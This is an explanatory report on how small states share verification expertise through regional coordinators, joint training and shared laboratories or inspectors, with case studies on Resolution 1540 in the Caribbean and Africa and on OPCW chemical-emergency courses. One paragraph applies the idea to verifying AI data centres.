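# Regional pooling of verification expertise among small states

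## Why small states lack verification staff and what they can share

In regional pooling, several neighbouring states share specialists, equipment or services that each would otherwise need separately. A small state here means one whose administration is too small to keep a full-time specialist in every field its treaties cover. Such states have turned to pooling for help with verification, which means checking by agreed methods whether a state or firm is keeping to a rule, and with the laws, licences and records that verification depends on. A small state may have one person for this work, while a large foreign ministry has a department. Finlay (2014), in *Southern Flows*, a volume on weapons controls in developing countries, reported that a single official there may handle the non-proliferation file "along with a dozen or more related and even unrelated issues". This is an impression from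 seven years of workshops and interviews, not a headcount, and it concerns poorer countries in general, but it fits what some governments still tell treaty bodies about their own offices.

A Security Council resolution on weapons of mass destruction and the treaty that bans chemical weapons show how much that official has to cover.

### What the two instruments require

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540* in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind every member state. The resolution is meant to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups and smuggling networks. States must not support such actors. They must also pass and enforce laws against making, acquiring, moving or using these weapons, and against helping or financing anyone who tries.

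The controls on materials are the most demanding part. Each state has to account for and secure sensitive items in production, storage and transport, protect them physically, and police its borders for trafficking. It also needs controls on export, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, with end-user checks, rules on financing, and penalties for violations.

States report on all this to the 1540 Committee, a subsidiary body of the Council. The Council only "calls upon" states to report, whereas it "decides" that they shall do the rest. *'Synergies of Strengths'* (Shirazyan, 2018) nonetheless treats reporting as mandatory, and nearly every state has now submitted a report.

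To carry out the resolution, a state needs a lawyer who can amend a penal code, a licensing officer who can read a technical specification, trained customs staff, someone who understands trade finance, and access to scientists in at least three fields.

The Chemical Weapons Convention places its own duties on its 193 member states. The treaty's permanent body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), lists them in a checklist for governments, the *National Implementation Framework*. The first item is a national authority, the office that carries out the treaty at home and deals with the OPCW. The state must also set criminal penalties for everything the treaty bans and enforce the rules on trade in listed chemicals. It must submit formal declarations of what it or its industry holds or does, which inspectors then check. It must receive those inspectors,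 grant them privileges and immunities, and see that the plants concerned are ready for them.

Part of this work does grow with industry, since states with fewer plants have fewer forms to file and fewer inspections to host. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 90 states had declared relevant activities for 2024 by the end of March 2026, and 11 more had filed to say they had none. The United States filed under all seven headings of the annual return and Seychelles under one, while the Maldives had nothing to declare.

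The legal groundwork stays the same size. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) sets out seven "initial measures" as the minimum for a state with no declarable chemical plant on its territory:

- legal definitions of the treaty's terms
- a control regime for toxic and listed chemicals, with reporting of imports and exports
- prohibitions
- penalties
- application of the criminal law to the state's own nationals abroad
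- a legal basis for issuing regulations
- a national authority

Seychelles needs these as much as Germany does. The work also continues after parliament passes the law. The treaty's members changed its strictest list of chemicals, effective June 2020, and every state then had to check whether its own laws needed amending. Five years later, the change had taken effect in the national law of 82 states, and 12 more were working on it. The other 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW that they had.

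Resolution 1540 does not exempt small states either. The Council recognises that some states lack the legal infrastructure, experience or resources to comply, and it invites others to help them without reducing their duties. However, most of the required laws and controls have to be "appropriate" as well as "effective", so a state with one port can reasonably run a smaller licensing office than a state with fifty.

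In *The 1540 Compass* (2013), from the Center for International Trade & Security, Michael Beck proposed a recognised standard for states that mainly handle goods in transit. He suggested Malta and Malaysia as better models for these states than the United States or Germany. About twelve years later, the 1540 Committee published its first reference guide on national export controls, which is voluntary. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs newsletter *1540 in Focus* (2026) calls the guide a key milestone.

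Even a small licensing office needs someone who knows what to look for. A country's exposure to trafficking also depends more on its ports and shipping routes than on its population, so a country that makes no dangerous goods can still be a transfer point for them. Beck cites Iran, which obtained nuclear components through free-trade zones in the United Arab Emirates.

Much of the work is the same however small the country is. A chemical weapons law takes about as long to draft for a hundred thousand people as for a hundred million, and the smaller country has far fewer lawyers to draft it. Pooling is attractive because several states can share work that none of them can reduce alone.

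### Three causes of weak implementation

By the OPCW's count, 63 of its 193 members still lacked legislation covering all seven initial measures at the end of July 2025. A state can lack such legislation because it has too few specialists, its government has other priorities, or a bill has never passed parliament. These causes often occur together, but they call for different remedies.

Evidence for the shortage of specialists comes mostly from officials. In 2025, a few governments told the OPCW that they struggled even to assess their own compliance, and blamed limited staff, turnover, poor record-keeping and a lack of technical expertise. Beck observed that even developed small countries may understand the need for controls but lack the people. By the March 2026 deadline for chemical declarations, Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore had warned the OPCW of difficulty in filing on time. The notice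 gives no reasons, so it proves little about staffing, but Ireland and Singapore are among the richest countries in the world.

Another sign of the staff shortage is that at least 29 states have reported under Resolution 1540 at some time without having a named official on the 1540 Committee's list. The 1540 Committee (2025) counted 185 states that had submitted at least one report. Earlier that year, the 1540 Committee (2025) counted 156 with a point of contact, the official a state names to handle Resolution 1540 matters. A state can have a consultant write a single report, but its point of contact has to stay in post to answer letters.

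Offers of help can make the shortage worse. Officials Beck interviewed described a stream of visiting delegations, each with its own action plan and acronyms, and were unsure where to begin. Finlay found that most requests from states were for money, while most offers were of technical assistance. The Committee meant to match requests with offers has had staffing trouble too. A United Nations summary of a Security Council briefing mentions 33 requests for assistance from 24 states and unfilled vacancies in the Committee's group of experts.

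Low priority is a different problem, and usually a reasonable choice by the government. First reports under Resolution 1540 were due in October 2004. In September, Hurricane Ivan destroyed about 90 percent of Grenada's housing and infrastructure and caused losses of roughly twice its annual economic output, as the Jamaican diplomat O'Neil Hamilton recounts in Finlay's volume. An extra export-control specialist would not have moved the resolution up the cabinet's agenda that autumn. Grenada's case was extreme, but the problem is common, and 62 states had still not filed a first report two years after the resolution was adopted. Finlay writes that none of the officials in the project disputed that terrorists should be kept from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, but nearly all could list threats closer to home.

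Tying weapons controls to help that governments already want seems to overcome the low priority they give these controls. Donors have done this with port security, disaster response or disease surveillance. Beck cites a North Korean ship that Panama stopped on suspicion of carrying drugs and found to be carrying weapons, a case in which the same inspection skills served both purposes.

Missing legislation is another problem. Of the 63 states with incomplete legislation, 27 had reported no implementing legislation, though 25 of those had a draft. In most of these 27 states, then, someone had already done at least some of the specialist's work, and the bill was waiting for ministers or parliament. Some drafts had sat for years, although other governments told the OPCW that they needed help with a new or updated text. Worldwide, the number of states with complete legislation rose only from 107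 in 2013 to 130 in 2025. The two states with no known draft were Eritrea and Papua New Guinea, and the only member without a national authority was Somalia. None of them is tiny, so size cannot be the whole explanation. The OPCW treats stalled bills partly as a political problem. During the year it ran a programme for four decision makers from a single state, to persuade them that the law mattered and to advise the state's delegation on how to argue for a bill at home.

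Sharing staff directly addresses only the shortage of specialists. A borrowed lawyer can draft a bill and explain it to a minister, but only the legislature can pass it. Sharing staff may also help indirectly. When no official has time for a file, nobody inside the government pushes for it, and a regional colleague who calls every month can supply some of that pressure. How much this helps depends on the colleague and on each country's politics.

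### Four forms of pooling

Neighbouring states can share verification expertise in four main ways. These ways differ in how much authority a government gives up, from almost none for a shared coordinator to a good deal for shared inspectors.

| Form | What the states share | What stays national |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regional coordinator | One expert's time, legal reviews, model laws, contacts with donors | Passing and enforcing laws, filing reports |
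| Joint training | Instructors, courses, practice sites | Choosing whom to send, keeping them in post, using what they learned |
| Shared laboratory | Chemists, instruments, quality control | Taking and guarding the sample, acting on the result |
| Shared inspectors | People who enter a site, check it against its records and report | Licensing, prosecution and, usually, responsibility for the result |

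A regional coordinator is a person whom a regional organization employs or names to help its members carry out an obligation. The Caribbean Community, a bloc of small island and coastal states, hired one for Resolution 1540. According to Shirazyan, the coordinator's main job is to compare each country's laws with the resolution, find the gaps, and draft a model law that governments can adapt. Shirazyan notes that regional organizations have no direct jurisdiction to implement the resolution, so the coordinator has no power over member states, which must take every step with legal force themselves. This makes it easy for governments to accept the arrangement but also to ignore it. The arrangement is also fragile because the money often comes from outside donors, and Shirazyan counts sustained funding among the conditions for success.

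Joint training requires hardly more, since a government only has to release an official for a few days. The 1540 Committee and Panama, for example, scheduled a course for 15 to 17 December 2025 for points of contact from Latin America and the Caribbean. Such training doesn't affect sovereignty, because the officers go home and use their own state's powers. The weak point is turnover. A one-person office loses everything the course taught when that person changes jobs, so the OPCW advises governments to record whom they have trained and to make participants pass on what they learned.

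For a laboratory, trust matters as much as skill, because a chemical analysis is of little use unless other people accept it. The OPCW designates certain laboratories to analyse samples for it. Its checklist treats having a national laboratory, and getting it designated, as good practices rather than obligations. A small state can therefore rely on a neighbour's laboratory without breaking any rule. But it has to let evidence leave the country, and if the case leads to a prosecution, its judges have to be willing to hear testimony from a foreign chemist.

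Shared inspectors, who serve several states through a regional body, are the largest step. An inspector enters private premises, reads confidential records and reaches a finding that may embarrass the state where the site stands. That state must formally delegate the task or power to the regional body, and may remain answerable for the result. It also needs domestic law to support inspections. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have already promised to admit OPCW inspectors, yet by July 2025 only 118 of them had reported full legal provisions on access to facilities and other inspection powers, according to the OPCW. Some of the rest have no plants to inspect. A regional team would start with less, because it would have no right of entry anywhere until the participating states wrote one into law.

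Small states could face an even more severe shortage of verification staff for artificial intelligence. A small state may host a data center, a building full of processors that train or run AI models, whose operator has far more technical staff than the government does. If that state promised other countries that the site would follow some rule, such as a limit on the number of chips or on the kind of model trained there, it would have to trust the operator's declaration or find outsiders able to check it. A shared regional team could provide them. No such team appears to exist for AI, and an international inspectorate, a global body that would inspect sites under a treaty, is only a proposal. The case for a regional team therefore has to rest on what neighbours have shared in other fields and on published proposals for verifying AI.

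## Regional coordinators under Resolution 1540 in the Caribbean and Africa

In January 2010 the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) formally began a programme in which one full-time coordinator helped 14 governments carry out Resolution 1540. Finlay calls the post the first of its kind. The African Union named a coordinator a year later, but chose an official who already ran a division. Every government in the Caribbean eventually filed its mandatory report with the 1540 Committee, but very few passed the trade laws that the resolution requires. Africa's record is harder to judge because the African Union seems to have published more about its meetings than about their results.

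### How the Caribbean came to act together

For several years after 2004, Caribbean governments mostly ignored the resolution. The 1540 Committee asked for reports and news of national action plans, and generally got no reply. O'Neil Hamilton, who became the coordinator, recalls this in Finlay's volume and attributes it partly to small bureaucracies and partly to outsiders who explained what the resolution required, but not how a state with almost no trade in strategic goods (items with a use in weapons programmes) should meet it. Earlier Council resolutions had burdened governments with reporting, and many had come to treat such requests as optional.

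The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, and the Stanley Foundation asked Caribbean officials what their countries needed, then looked for weapons-control aid that would pay for some of it. They did this with Finnish support, at the request of the 1540 Committee's chairman. The officials talked about hurricanes, public health and youth gangs, and chose to start with port security.

Jamaica hosted a workshop on the resolution in 2007. According to a US diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, participants wanted to know what conditions came with assistance and what the Committee did with requests for it. The Committee described itself as a clearinghouse that would pass requests to possible donors but would not press any particular donor to meet them. A small state with no one to chase donors on its behalf could therefore be left waiting. Participants had different views on CARICOM's role.

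The precedent for acting together was the security plan for the 2007 Cricket World Cup, which the Caribbean hosted. CARICOM's heads of government adopted the plan that February, and under it small states pooled police and soldiers for the tournament. *CARICOM states moving together to implement WMD non-proliferation*, an account of a CARICOM release in the Guyanese newspaper Stabroek News, reports that Hamilton's committee later turned to that plan when it looked for a way around members' shortages of staff and money. In June 2008 CARICOM's ambassadors at the United Nations recommended that the region carry out the resolution collectively.

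Small states can pool expertise more easily for a tournament than for an open-ended legal duty, because a tournament has a fixed date and then ends. Six years after the games, Hamilton wrote that several member states had found it hard to maintain the detection skills they had built for them.

CARICOM also asked the 1540 Committee for help with three tasks, which CARICOM's *The Current Challenge* sets out:

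- a thorough review of the legal basis for export controls in each member state
- identification of the gaps
- comprehensive regional mechanisms to close them

Outside lawyers could review the laws and find the gaps, but closing those gaps would require votes in national parliaments. At that point, no member state had a comprehensive export control law.

### What the coordinator did

Hamilton had handled security preparations for the World Cup in Jamaica. Shirazyan gives much of the credit for the programme to Hamilton's knowledge of local security priorities and his good relations with UN officials.

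The United States paid for the post. Hamilton writes that the State Department also paid for the work on legislation, while Shirazyan mentions money from the Department of Energy. Both are probably right, since the Energy Department's nuclear security agency helped run some of the training. Canada started contributing in 2015 and had given more than CDN$1.1 million by April 2019, according to Hamilton's slides from Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Regional Caribbean Parliamentary Workshop*. That is roughly CDN$300,000 a year, or a little over CDN$20,000 for each of the 14 countries, which would not have been enough for any of them to hire its own specialist team.

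The Center for International Trade & Security at the University of Georgia took on the legal review as a one-year project. It planned "table-top" evaluations, comparing each country's laws with the resolution without inspecting how officials applied them. It would list the gaps in physical protection, finance, export controls and border security, and then propose a model legal framework. The coordinator was to identify which institutions were too weak to apply such a framework and what training they needed.

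Shirazyan writes that the team also asked which agencies had the power to enforce trade controls and whether they had experience doing so. Many states had no system of strategic trade controls, which was why they needed the model framework.

The same legal work could serve several treaties. A law that controls dangerous chemicals, for instance, helps a state meet both the Chemical Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540, and Hamilton made a similar case for the biological and nuclear treaties. This saves work for a government with only one official handling these obligations, who can take one bill to parliament and report it to several bodies.

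Training began in July 2010 with what CARICOM describes as the Caribbean's first course in commodity identification, held with the US nuclear security agency and the University of the West Indies. Such courses aim to help customs officers spot goods that could be used in a weapons programme. International control lists are hard to use at the dockside because they define items by technical function. In Finlay's volume, Hamilton instead grouped goods by what an officer can see and check, such as size, weight, markings, packaging and declared value. An officer then doesn't need to know how a pump works, only that this type of pump warrants a phone call. CARICOM scheduled further sessions with the OPCW on customs and chemicals, with the World Customs Organization on identifying suspect shipments, and with the World Health Organization on disaster response.

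The programme also produced a regional list of sensitive goods. Wilton Park's *Strengthening strategic trade controls in the Caribbean* describes a forum whose participants set out to draft a licensing framework that member states could adopt and an outline of a control list. The Caribbean Control List that followed isn't legally binding. Officers in Bridgetown and Kingston can use it to look for the same goods, but it gives them no power to hold a shipment. Hamilton told the legislators in 2019 that the list was having a measurable impact, but he gave no measurements.

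By then the coordinator's job had grown. Hamilton had joined a regional body on health security in May 2017, and from that August the programme worked more closely with the World Organisation for Animal Health. This made sense because governments cared about epidemics and the biological weapons treaty covers some of the same ground. The region had a chikungunya outbreak in 2014, and Ebola had shown how much harm weak disease surveillance could do. But the expansion also left one programme dealing with 14 governments, three weapons treaties, a Security Council resolution and disease outbreaks, a workload similar to that of the overloaded national officials it had set out to help.

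### Reports, laws and enforcement

Reporting improved most. Finlay writes that two years after the resolution was adopted, no CARICOM member had met even the resolution's most basic obligation. Hamilton, in the same book, writes that by 2006 two members had filed reports that adequately described their own measures, while other reports from the region offered little more than cursory statements on subjects such as terrorism laws or pesticide control. They may have been counting different things, or counting at different times of the year. The change was large by either account, since every government in the region had submitted a report by 2014.

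The programme does not fully explain that. Nearly every state has now reported, including many that never had a regional coordinator, so Caribbean states would probably have submitted some of their reports without the programme. Others may have arrived between 2006 and the programme's formal start in 2010.

Much of the praise also comes from people with a stake in the programme. Finlay led the Stimson project that developed the approach, and his book presents its results. During his time as coordinator, Hamilton wrote the Caribbean chapter and was a visiting fellow at the Stimson Center. The claim in the Stabroek News that others had recognised the Caribbean approach as a model came from CARICOM's own press release. Shirazyan, who does not appear to have been involved in the programme, also calls it a success story, but she describes what Hamilton's team did and names no national law that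 resulted.

The legal record is much thinner. In April 2019, more than nine years into the programme, Hamilton named only two members with relevant laws in slides for Parliamentarians for Global Action. Jamaica had passed a nuclear safety law in June 2015. Grenada had a law aimed at the resolution's main requirements, but not the regulatory framework that would have helped officials enforce it. Trinidad and Tobago, whose large petrochemical industry gives it more to control than most of its neighbours, had no law dealing directly with dual-use materials (those with both civilian and weapons uses). The slides concerned strategic goods and the misuse of science, so Hamilton may have left out other kinds of laws, such as those on chemical weapons.

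He said governments did not make time for the bills because they did not see trade in strategic goods as an urgent threat. The coordinator had a model law, money for workshops and, by 2019, long experience of making the case, but most cabinets still gave priority to other matters.

The laws that have clearly followed concern financing. Barbados's *Anti-Terrorism (Amendment) Act, 2019* made it an offence to provide funds or services for use by anyone under a counter-proliferation order, or by state actors tied to a weapons programme. In August 2020, St Kitts and Nevis passed a bill against the financing of weapons of mass destruction, according to its government's information service, SKNIS (2020). An amendment in November 2024 widened the range of businesses covered and strengthened the power to freeze assets, according to SKNIS (2024).

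Resolution 1540 requires controls on financing, so these laws count as progress, but they don't help a customs officer decide whether a piece of machinery needs an export licence. It also isn't obvious that the CARICOM programme led to them, because international standards against financial crime call for similar rules, and small states with offshore banks have strong commercial reasons to comply.

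Neither CARICOM nor its donors appear to have published figures on licences refused or shipments stopped, which would be the best evidence of better control. Hamilton himself later argued, in *Beyond Performative Non-Proliferation* (2024), that reporting duties had often made non-proliferation work in poorer countries "largely performative". Governments were sending in more reports, but the reports did not necessarily describe stronger laws. Officials who had built up expertise kept leaving, which interrupted the work they had started.

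The essay covers Africa, Asia and Latin America as well as the Caribbean, and it gives no figures for individual countries. Still, it deserves more weight than the earlier praise, because Hamilton had spent years running such programmes and had good reason to present them well.

### What became of the Caribbean post

The post of CARICOM coordinator existed in April 2019, when O'Neil Hamilton signed his slides with that title. From 2021 he ran a similar programme at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime for states in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. His profile on the website of the University of the West Indies' Centre for Biosecurity Studies, *Mr. O'Neil Hamilton*, calls him the "immediate former" CARICOM coordinator.

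No successor to Hamilton appears in recent UN accounts of regional work. In May 2026 the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) held its first meeting of 1540 regional coordinators. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Organization of American States (OAS), and the coordinators for Africa and the Asia-Pacific region took part, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026). CARICOM was not among them. It is also missing from the United Nations' *Points of Contact*, a list of contacts at international and regional organisations, but that proves little, because an older version of the list, probably from when Hamilton was in post, omits CARICOM too.

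The post has most likely lapsed, although CARICOM does not seem to have announced its end. The work appears to have passed to the OAS, which covers the whole hemisphere. *The 1540 Compass*, now a UN journal, lists Marcelo Martínez of the OAS committee against terrorism as an adviser to the journal and regional coordinator for the resolution. In February 2026 the OAS brought together organisations working on the resolution in Latin America and the Caribbean, and they mapped the pending requests for help.

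Training has also shifted from the Caribbean to the wider region. In 2019, the 1540 programme held a course specifically for points of contact in CARICOM states. The next course, funded by the European Union and held in Panama in December 2025, covered all of Latin America and the Caribbean and drew officials from 27 countries, according to UNODA's *Training Course for UNSCR 1540 Points of Contact*. A larger course costs less per person and brings more donors together, but an island with one port now shares its instructors with much bigger mainland states that have different problems.

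In Paris in February 2026, UNODA officials proposed a project to help small island states keep weapons materials away from non-state actors. It would be very similar to the programme CARICOM had begun sixteen years earlier. The officials wanted a structured approach tailored to the islands' needs, and they were looking for partners and money. The coordinators for Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and the OAS have since been exploring ways to take the project forward.

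### The African Union's coordinator

The African Union named its coordinator in 2011, the year the Security Council urged regional organisations to designate a contact for Resolution 1540. It chose Tarek Sharif, head of the Defence and Security Division of its Commission. In January 2013 the Union's Assembly called for full implementation of the resolution and asked the Commission to support member states. An acting director at the African Union gave this account at a conference in Addis Ababa in April 2016. The Assembly is made up of heads of state, so its decision gave stronger formal backing than the ambassadors' recommendation that began the Caribbean effort.

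The job itself was much smaller. Shirazyan writes that the African Union gave responsibility for the resolution to a dedicated unit, but Sharif's division also handled the rest of the continent's defence and security business. A later contact on the UN list was an expert on the Union's common defence policy, so he too seems to have had other duties. This matters because a coordinator's most useful work is slow. A full-time coordinator can compare national laws clause by clause and keep calling the same official until a draft law advances. A division head can give the subject some standing, open a conference and write to ministers, but is unlikely to go through the penal codes of 54 countries.

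The African Union has mostly acted as a convener. By April 2016, 16 of its members had formally asked the 1540 Committee for help. The Commission met possible providers in Vienna in September 2015 to discuss those needs, and the conference in Addis Ababa then brought providers and requesting states together for two days. This went further than the clearinghouse the Committee had described in Jamaica, because a donor finds it harder to ignore a request when the official who wrote it is present. South Korea, the United States and the European Union paid for the conference through the UN. The speech included a claim of "significant progress" across Africa but no count of new laws or completed projects.

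Training for points of contact has been irregular. The African Union and the 1540 Committee hosted courses in August 2018 and March 2019. According to the United Nations' *Information Note*, the Committee and Mozambique hosted the third in November 2024, and officials from 42 states attended. Given the turnover that Hamilton describes, many of the people trained in 2019 had probably left the role by then. As participants in the Panama course discussed, neither Resolution 1540 nor the resolutions that followed it define a point of contact's responsibilities, so each state decides for itself.

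The African Union and UNODA held their first joint workshop, on biosecurity and strategic trade controls, in Addis Ababa on 4 and 5 August 2026. Fifteen years after the Union named a coordinator, participants thought several areas still needed work. The African Union's (2026) list of these areas begins with bringing international rules into national law and includes naming competent authorities, improving laboratories and finding lasting finance.

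A UN-employed coordinator now does some of the detailed follow-up in Africa. In April 2026, UNODA's regional coordinator for Africa, Jiaming Miao, joined a workshop on biological weapons in Liberia and talked to officials there about Resolution 1540. UNODA reports that they discussed updating Liberia's points of contact and revising its national report, last submitted in 2013. Miao's side also provided templates and promised further technical support. This is much closer to Hamilton's work in the Caribbean than a continental conference is, although Miao has far more countries to cover than Hamilton does.

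A UN post is not necessarily more secure. In November 2025, UNODA presented donors with a proposal to continue the work of its coordinator for Asia and the Pacific, and at a UN meeting in March 2026, officials said funding was increasingly constrained and competitive.

Neighbours can also help each other without a coordinator. In November 2025, according to the United Nations' list of recent events, officials from Botswana and South Africa spent three days in Pretoria on a peer-to-peer exercise about export and border controls. Such an arrangement needs only two willing governments, but a state with no experienced neighbour can't use it.

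### Too many focal points

Many organisations offer help to small states. In December 2016 the African Union and the Institute for Security Studies, a South African research organisation, held a one-day seminar in Addis Ababa to map the assistance available to African states. The seminar was built around a 95-page directory of providers. *Non-proliferation assistance*, a participant's account on the disarmament blog The Trench, notes that speakers from different organisations described similar and sometimes overlapping work. Each also wanted a national focal point, meaning an official to deal with in every country.

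The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires each member to have a national authority. Members of the biological weapons treaty have each agreed to name a contact, though only 110 of 178 had done so by that December. The 1540 Committee also asks for a point of contact, and assistance programmes may want their own. In a small state, one person may hold several of these roles, or they may be split among people in different ministries who each know part of the subject and have never met. The blogger worried most about the second arrangement and suspected that providers were unintentionally encouraging it.

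Providers at the seminar were less concerned. Some argued that chemical, biological and nuclear work involves different people inside a government, and that each organisation has its own mandate and works at its own level of administration. One speaker said he might need to approach different ministries depending on the subject. The blogger also wondered whether everyone meant the same thing by "focal point", since some speakers seemed to use it for any useful contact inside a country rather than an official who represents it.

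Nobody at the seminar counted the focal points in any country or the hours they spent on donors, so the criticism remains an informed impression. But it fits other reports. Officials elsewhere had complained of too many visiting delegations, and when the OAS gathered organisations working in the Americas in 2026, one stated aim was still to reduce duplication.

The blogger wanted providers to insist on one focal point for all these weapons treaties, backed by every relevant department. Hamilton made a similar recommendation in 2024, for a central national authority on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters, and gave Jamaica and Botswana as examples. One office can apply a single set of licences and inspections, and some of its knowledge remains when an official leaves. Choosing the official is still difficult because, as one seminar participant pointed out, someone too senior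 is hard to reach and someone too junior can't get other ministries to act.

A regional coordinator could save several governments a round of meetings each by gathering their requests and taking them to donors. A coordinator who arrived with a separate action plan would add to their work, because they would have another delegation to receive.

### Four conditions for success

Shirazyan concluded from the Caribbean, African and European experience that, to be effective on Resolution 1540, a regional organisation needs political support for the resolution, a dedicated coordinator, sustained funding, and a benefit for both the region and the UN.

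| Condition | CARICOM | African Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political support | Ambassadors' recommendation in 2008, formal programme from 2010 | Assembly decision in 2013 |
| Coordinator | Full-time post, filled until at least April 2019 | Title added to a division head's job in 2011 |
| Steady funding | US and later Canadian grants, with no sign of a permanent budget | Donor contributions to particular events |
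| Mutual benefit | Port security, disaster response and disease surveillance | Early scepticism, easing as aid for health and biosecurity arrived |

CARICOM met all four conditions reasonably well for most of a decade, which yielded reports, training, a model law and, by Hamilton's count, two national laws. The conditions therefore look like a decent guide to whether a regional programme will be active, but a poor one to whether its members will legislate. The African Union had a stronger political decision than CARICOM but a weaker coordinator, and it produced mostly meetings, as one would expect if the full-time post matters. The comparison is loose, because the Union has several times as many members and they differ far more from one another.

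The attempt to repeat the Caribbean approach in the Middle East failed. Stimson and the Stanley Foundation offered governments there the same exchange of security aid for cooperation, but the governments did not take it up. According to Finlay, talk of non-proliferation in the region stirred up hostility towards countries that had not kept their own promises to disarm. He also observes that oil-rich Gulf states needed a very different strategy from poorer East African ones, presumably because a government that can buy its own port scanners has little reason to accept conditions for them. Outside money and expertise did not make up for the lack of political support or, in the richest states, for the limited benefit.

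This fits Shirazyan's conditions, but it is only one failure. She derived the conditions from three organisations she had chosen for their leadership, so they may include features that unsuccessful bodies share. CARICOM's later history could have provided a better test. If the post ended because the grants did, that would be good evidence for the funding condition, but neither CARICOM nor its donors seem to have explained what happened.

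All four conditions also concern the regional organisation and its partners. The Caribbean programme slowed down after the model law reached national governments, a stage that none of the conditions covers. Jamaica, one of the two countries on Hamilton's 2019 list, is also his example of a state with a national regulator for hazardous substances, so it had officials with their own reason to want the rules. This is a single case, and Jamaica is one of CARICOM's larger members. A country of a hundred thousand people would find such a regulator much harder to staff.

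## Regional training under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The CARICOM coordinator could take a model law to 14 governments, but each still needed people who could apply it. The OPCW has trained Caribbean officials in regional groups since around the 2007 Cricket World Cup, with British support. Its main courses there prepare firefighters, police and soldiers for a chemical emergency. They don't cover the declarations and inspections used to verify the chemical industry.

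### Emergency protection and industry verification

Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the right to ask for help if someone uses chemical weapons against it or threatens to. Training under this article teaches people to recognise a toxic release, put on protective suits, detect and sample the substance, decontaminate victims and take charge of the scene. The OPCW held 55 such activities for more than 1,100 participants in 2025, according to its *Status of Implementation of Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026).

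Article VI covers ordinary industry and requires states to declare plants and admit inspectors. Each state must make sure that toxic chemicals on its territory are used only for peaceful purposes. Officials have to find out which firms make, use or trade in the relevant chemicals, collect their figures, file them on time and accompany inspectors around the plants. If one country reports exporting forty tonnes of a listed chemical and its neighbour reports importing thirty, officials in both countries have to find out why.

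Training for chemical emergencies does not help a state make its declarations under the treaty. Two of Trinidad and Tobago's main exports, ammonia and methanol, illustrate the difference. An ammonia leak can kill, so a fire crew near an ammonia plant needs to train for one. But ammonia contains no carbon and is not on the treaty's lists, so a plant that makes only ammonia has nothing to declare. Methanol is a carbon compound, and under the treaty's rules for general chemical production, a state must declare a site that makes more than 200 tonnes of such compounds a year. Inspectors may then visit the site.

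Emergency trainees learn to take samples and to keep a chain of custody, the record of who held a sample at every moment. Industry inspectors need the same skills when an inspection involves sampling, but they also have to compare a plant's equipment and production records with its declaration, which emergency courses don't cover.

The OPCW lists its course on declarations and inspections among its national implementation programmes, separately from its training for emergencies. Attendance can differ widely. Four Africans, from Burundi, the Gambia, Kenya and Morocco, took the declarations course online in April 2025, according to *The Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), an OPCW report. One emergency course in Uganda the previous December had 35 participants. The difference doesn't prove that verification training is neglected, since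 many African states have little industry to declare and officials can also learn about declarations at regional meetings. But the total number of people given "chemical weapons training" is a poor measure of how many can do verification work.

### The Caribbean courses

The World Cup prompted the OPCW's first regional training in the Caribbean, according to the UK government's *Jamaica hosts Nobel Peace Prize Winners for regional Chemical Weapons Training*. Jamaica hosted the five-day course at Runaway Bay in October 2013, the fifth year of British funding. The group then had ten member states, and CARICOM and the Caribbean's disaster management agency also took part. Britain wanted the region's disaster bodies to absorb the training over time so that neighbours could respond to a major incident together.

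The British government described the course as annual in 2013, but it later became less regular. After a course in January 2023, the next in the region was held in Bridgetown, Barbados, from 23 to 28 February 2025. *Ten Caribbean states in UK-supported chemical warfare agents detection and identification training* (2025), a British High Commission release carried in the St Vincent newspaper Searchlight, lists the agencies that sent people. Ten states took part, eight of them from the 2013 group. The Bahamas and Belize were new, and Guyana and Saint Lucia, which had been in the 2013 group, did not take part.

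Twelve agencies sent trainees, eight of them police forces, fire services or defence forces. The other four worked on laboratory analysis, environmental health or standards, which makes sense where the person best able to identify an unknown powder may work for the bureau of standards. No customs service or foreign ministry sent anyone. Trinidad and Tobago sent its Defence Force, although its foreign ministry handles the treaty's paperwork.

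Britain's Ministry of Defence helped run the course. After an introduction to the treaty, the trainees put on protective equipment and practised detecting chemical agents and managing an emergency. They finished with a simulated incident and assessed their own performance, aiming to improve their organisations at home.

The OPCW and Barbados held another course in Bridgetown a year later, from 23 to 27 February 2026. The OPCW's *Training Course for Caribbean States Parties on the Detection, Sampling, and Identification* (2025) gives a provisional programme with about fifteen hours of practice and eight and a half hours of lectures. On Monday the trainees were to learn about chemical agents and get used to their protective suits. Tuesday was for sampling, and Wednesday for detection devices and custody forms. On Thursday they would practise decontamination and sampling in harder scenarios,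 and on Friday morning they would do a two-hour final exercise.

One half-hour talk covered the treaty, the OPCW and the regional work under Article X. The programme had no session on declaring a plant or receiving an industry inspection.

The OPCW offered to sponsor up to 20 specialists, paying for their travel, hotel, insurance and lunches, plus a small allowance. It particularly wanted people from states with no ability to take and analyse samples. But it also expected applicants to know the principles of first response already and, ideally, to have completed one of its full training cycles. A country starting from nothing would have trouble finding such a candidate.

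Barbados Today's *Caribbean ports face chemical risks despite no domestic threat* reports that Anthony Headley, director of Barbados's Environmental Protection Department, was more concerned about chlorine from water treatment and about pesticides than about a chemical attack. Nobody at the opening said that the country faced one. Headley said the methods for handling a chemical weapon and a chemical spill are basically the same. A government therefore has good reason to release a firefighter for a week of training even if it considers nerve agents a remote problem.

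Headley said that Barbados had trained more than 68 people since 2007, including at least three as instructors. He said trained staff had secured the scene when a white powder was found at a trade union, and again at a recent fire. These incidents are the best evidence that the courses have been useful, though the account comes from an official with a stake in the programme and gives few details. He also said that the instructors for the 2026 course came from North America, Europe and Argentina. After almost twenty years, the region still depended on outsiders to teach the course and help pay for it.

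### An East African course with a refresher

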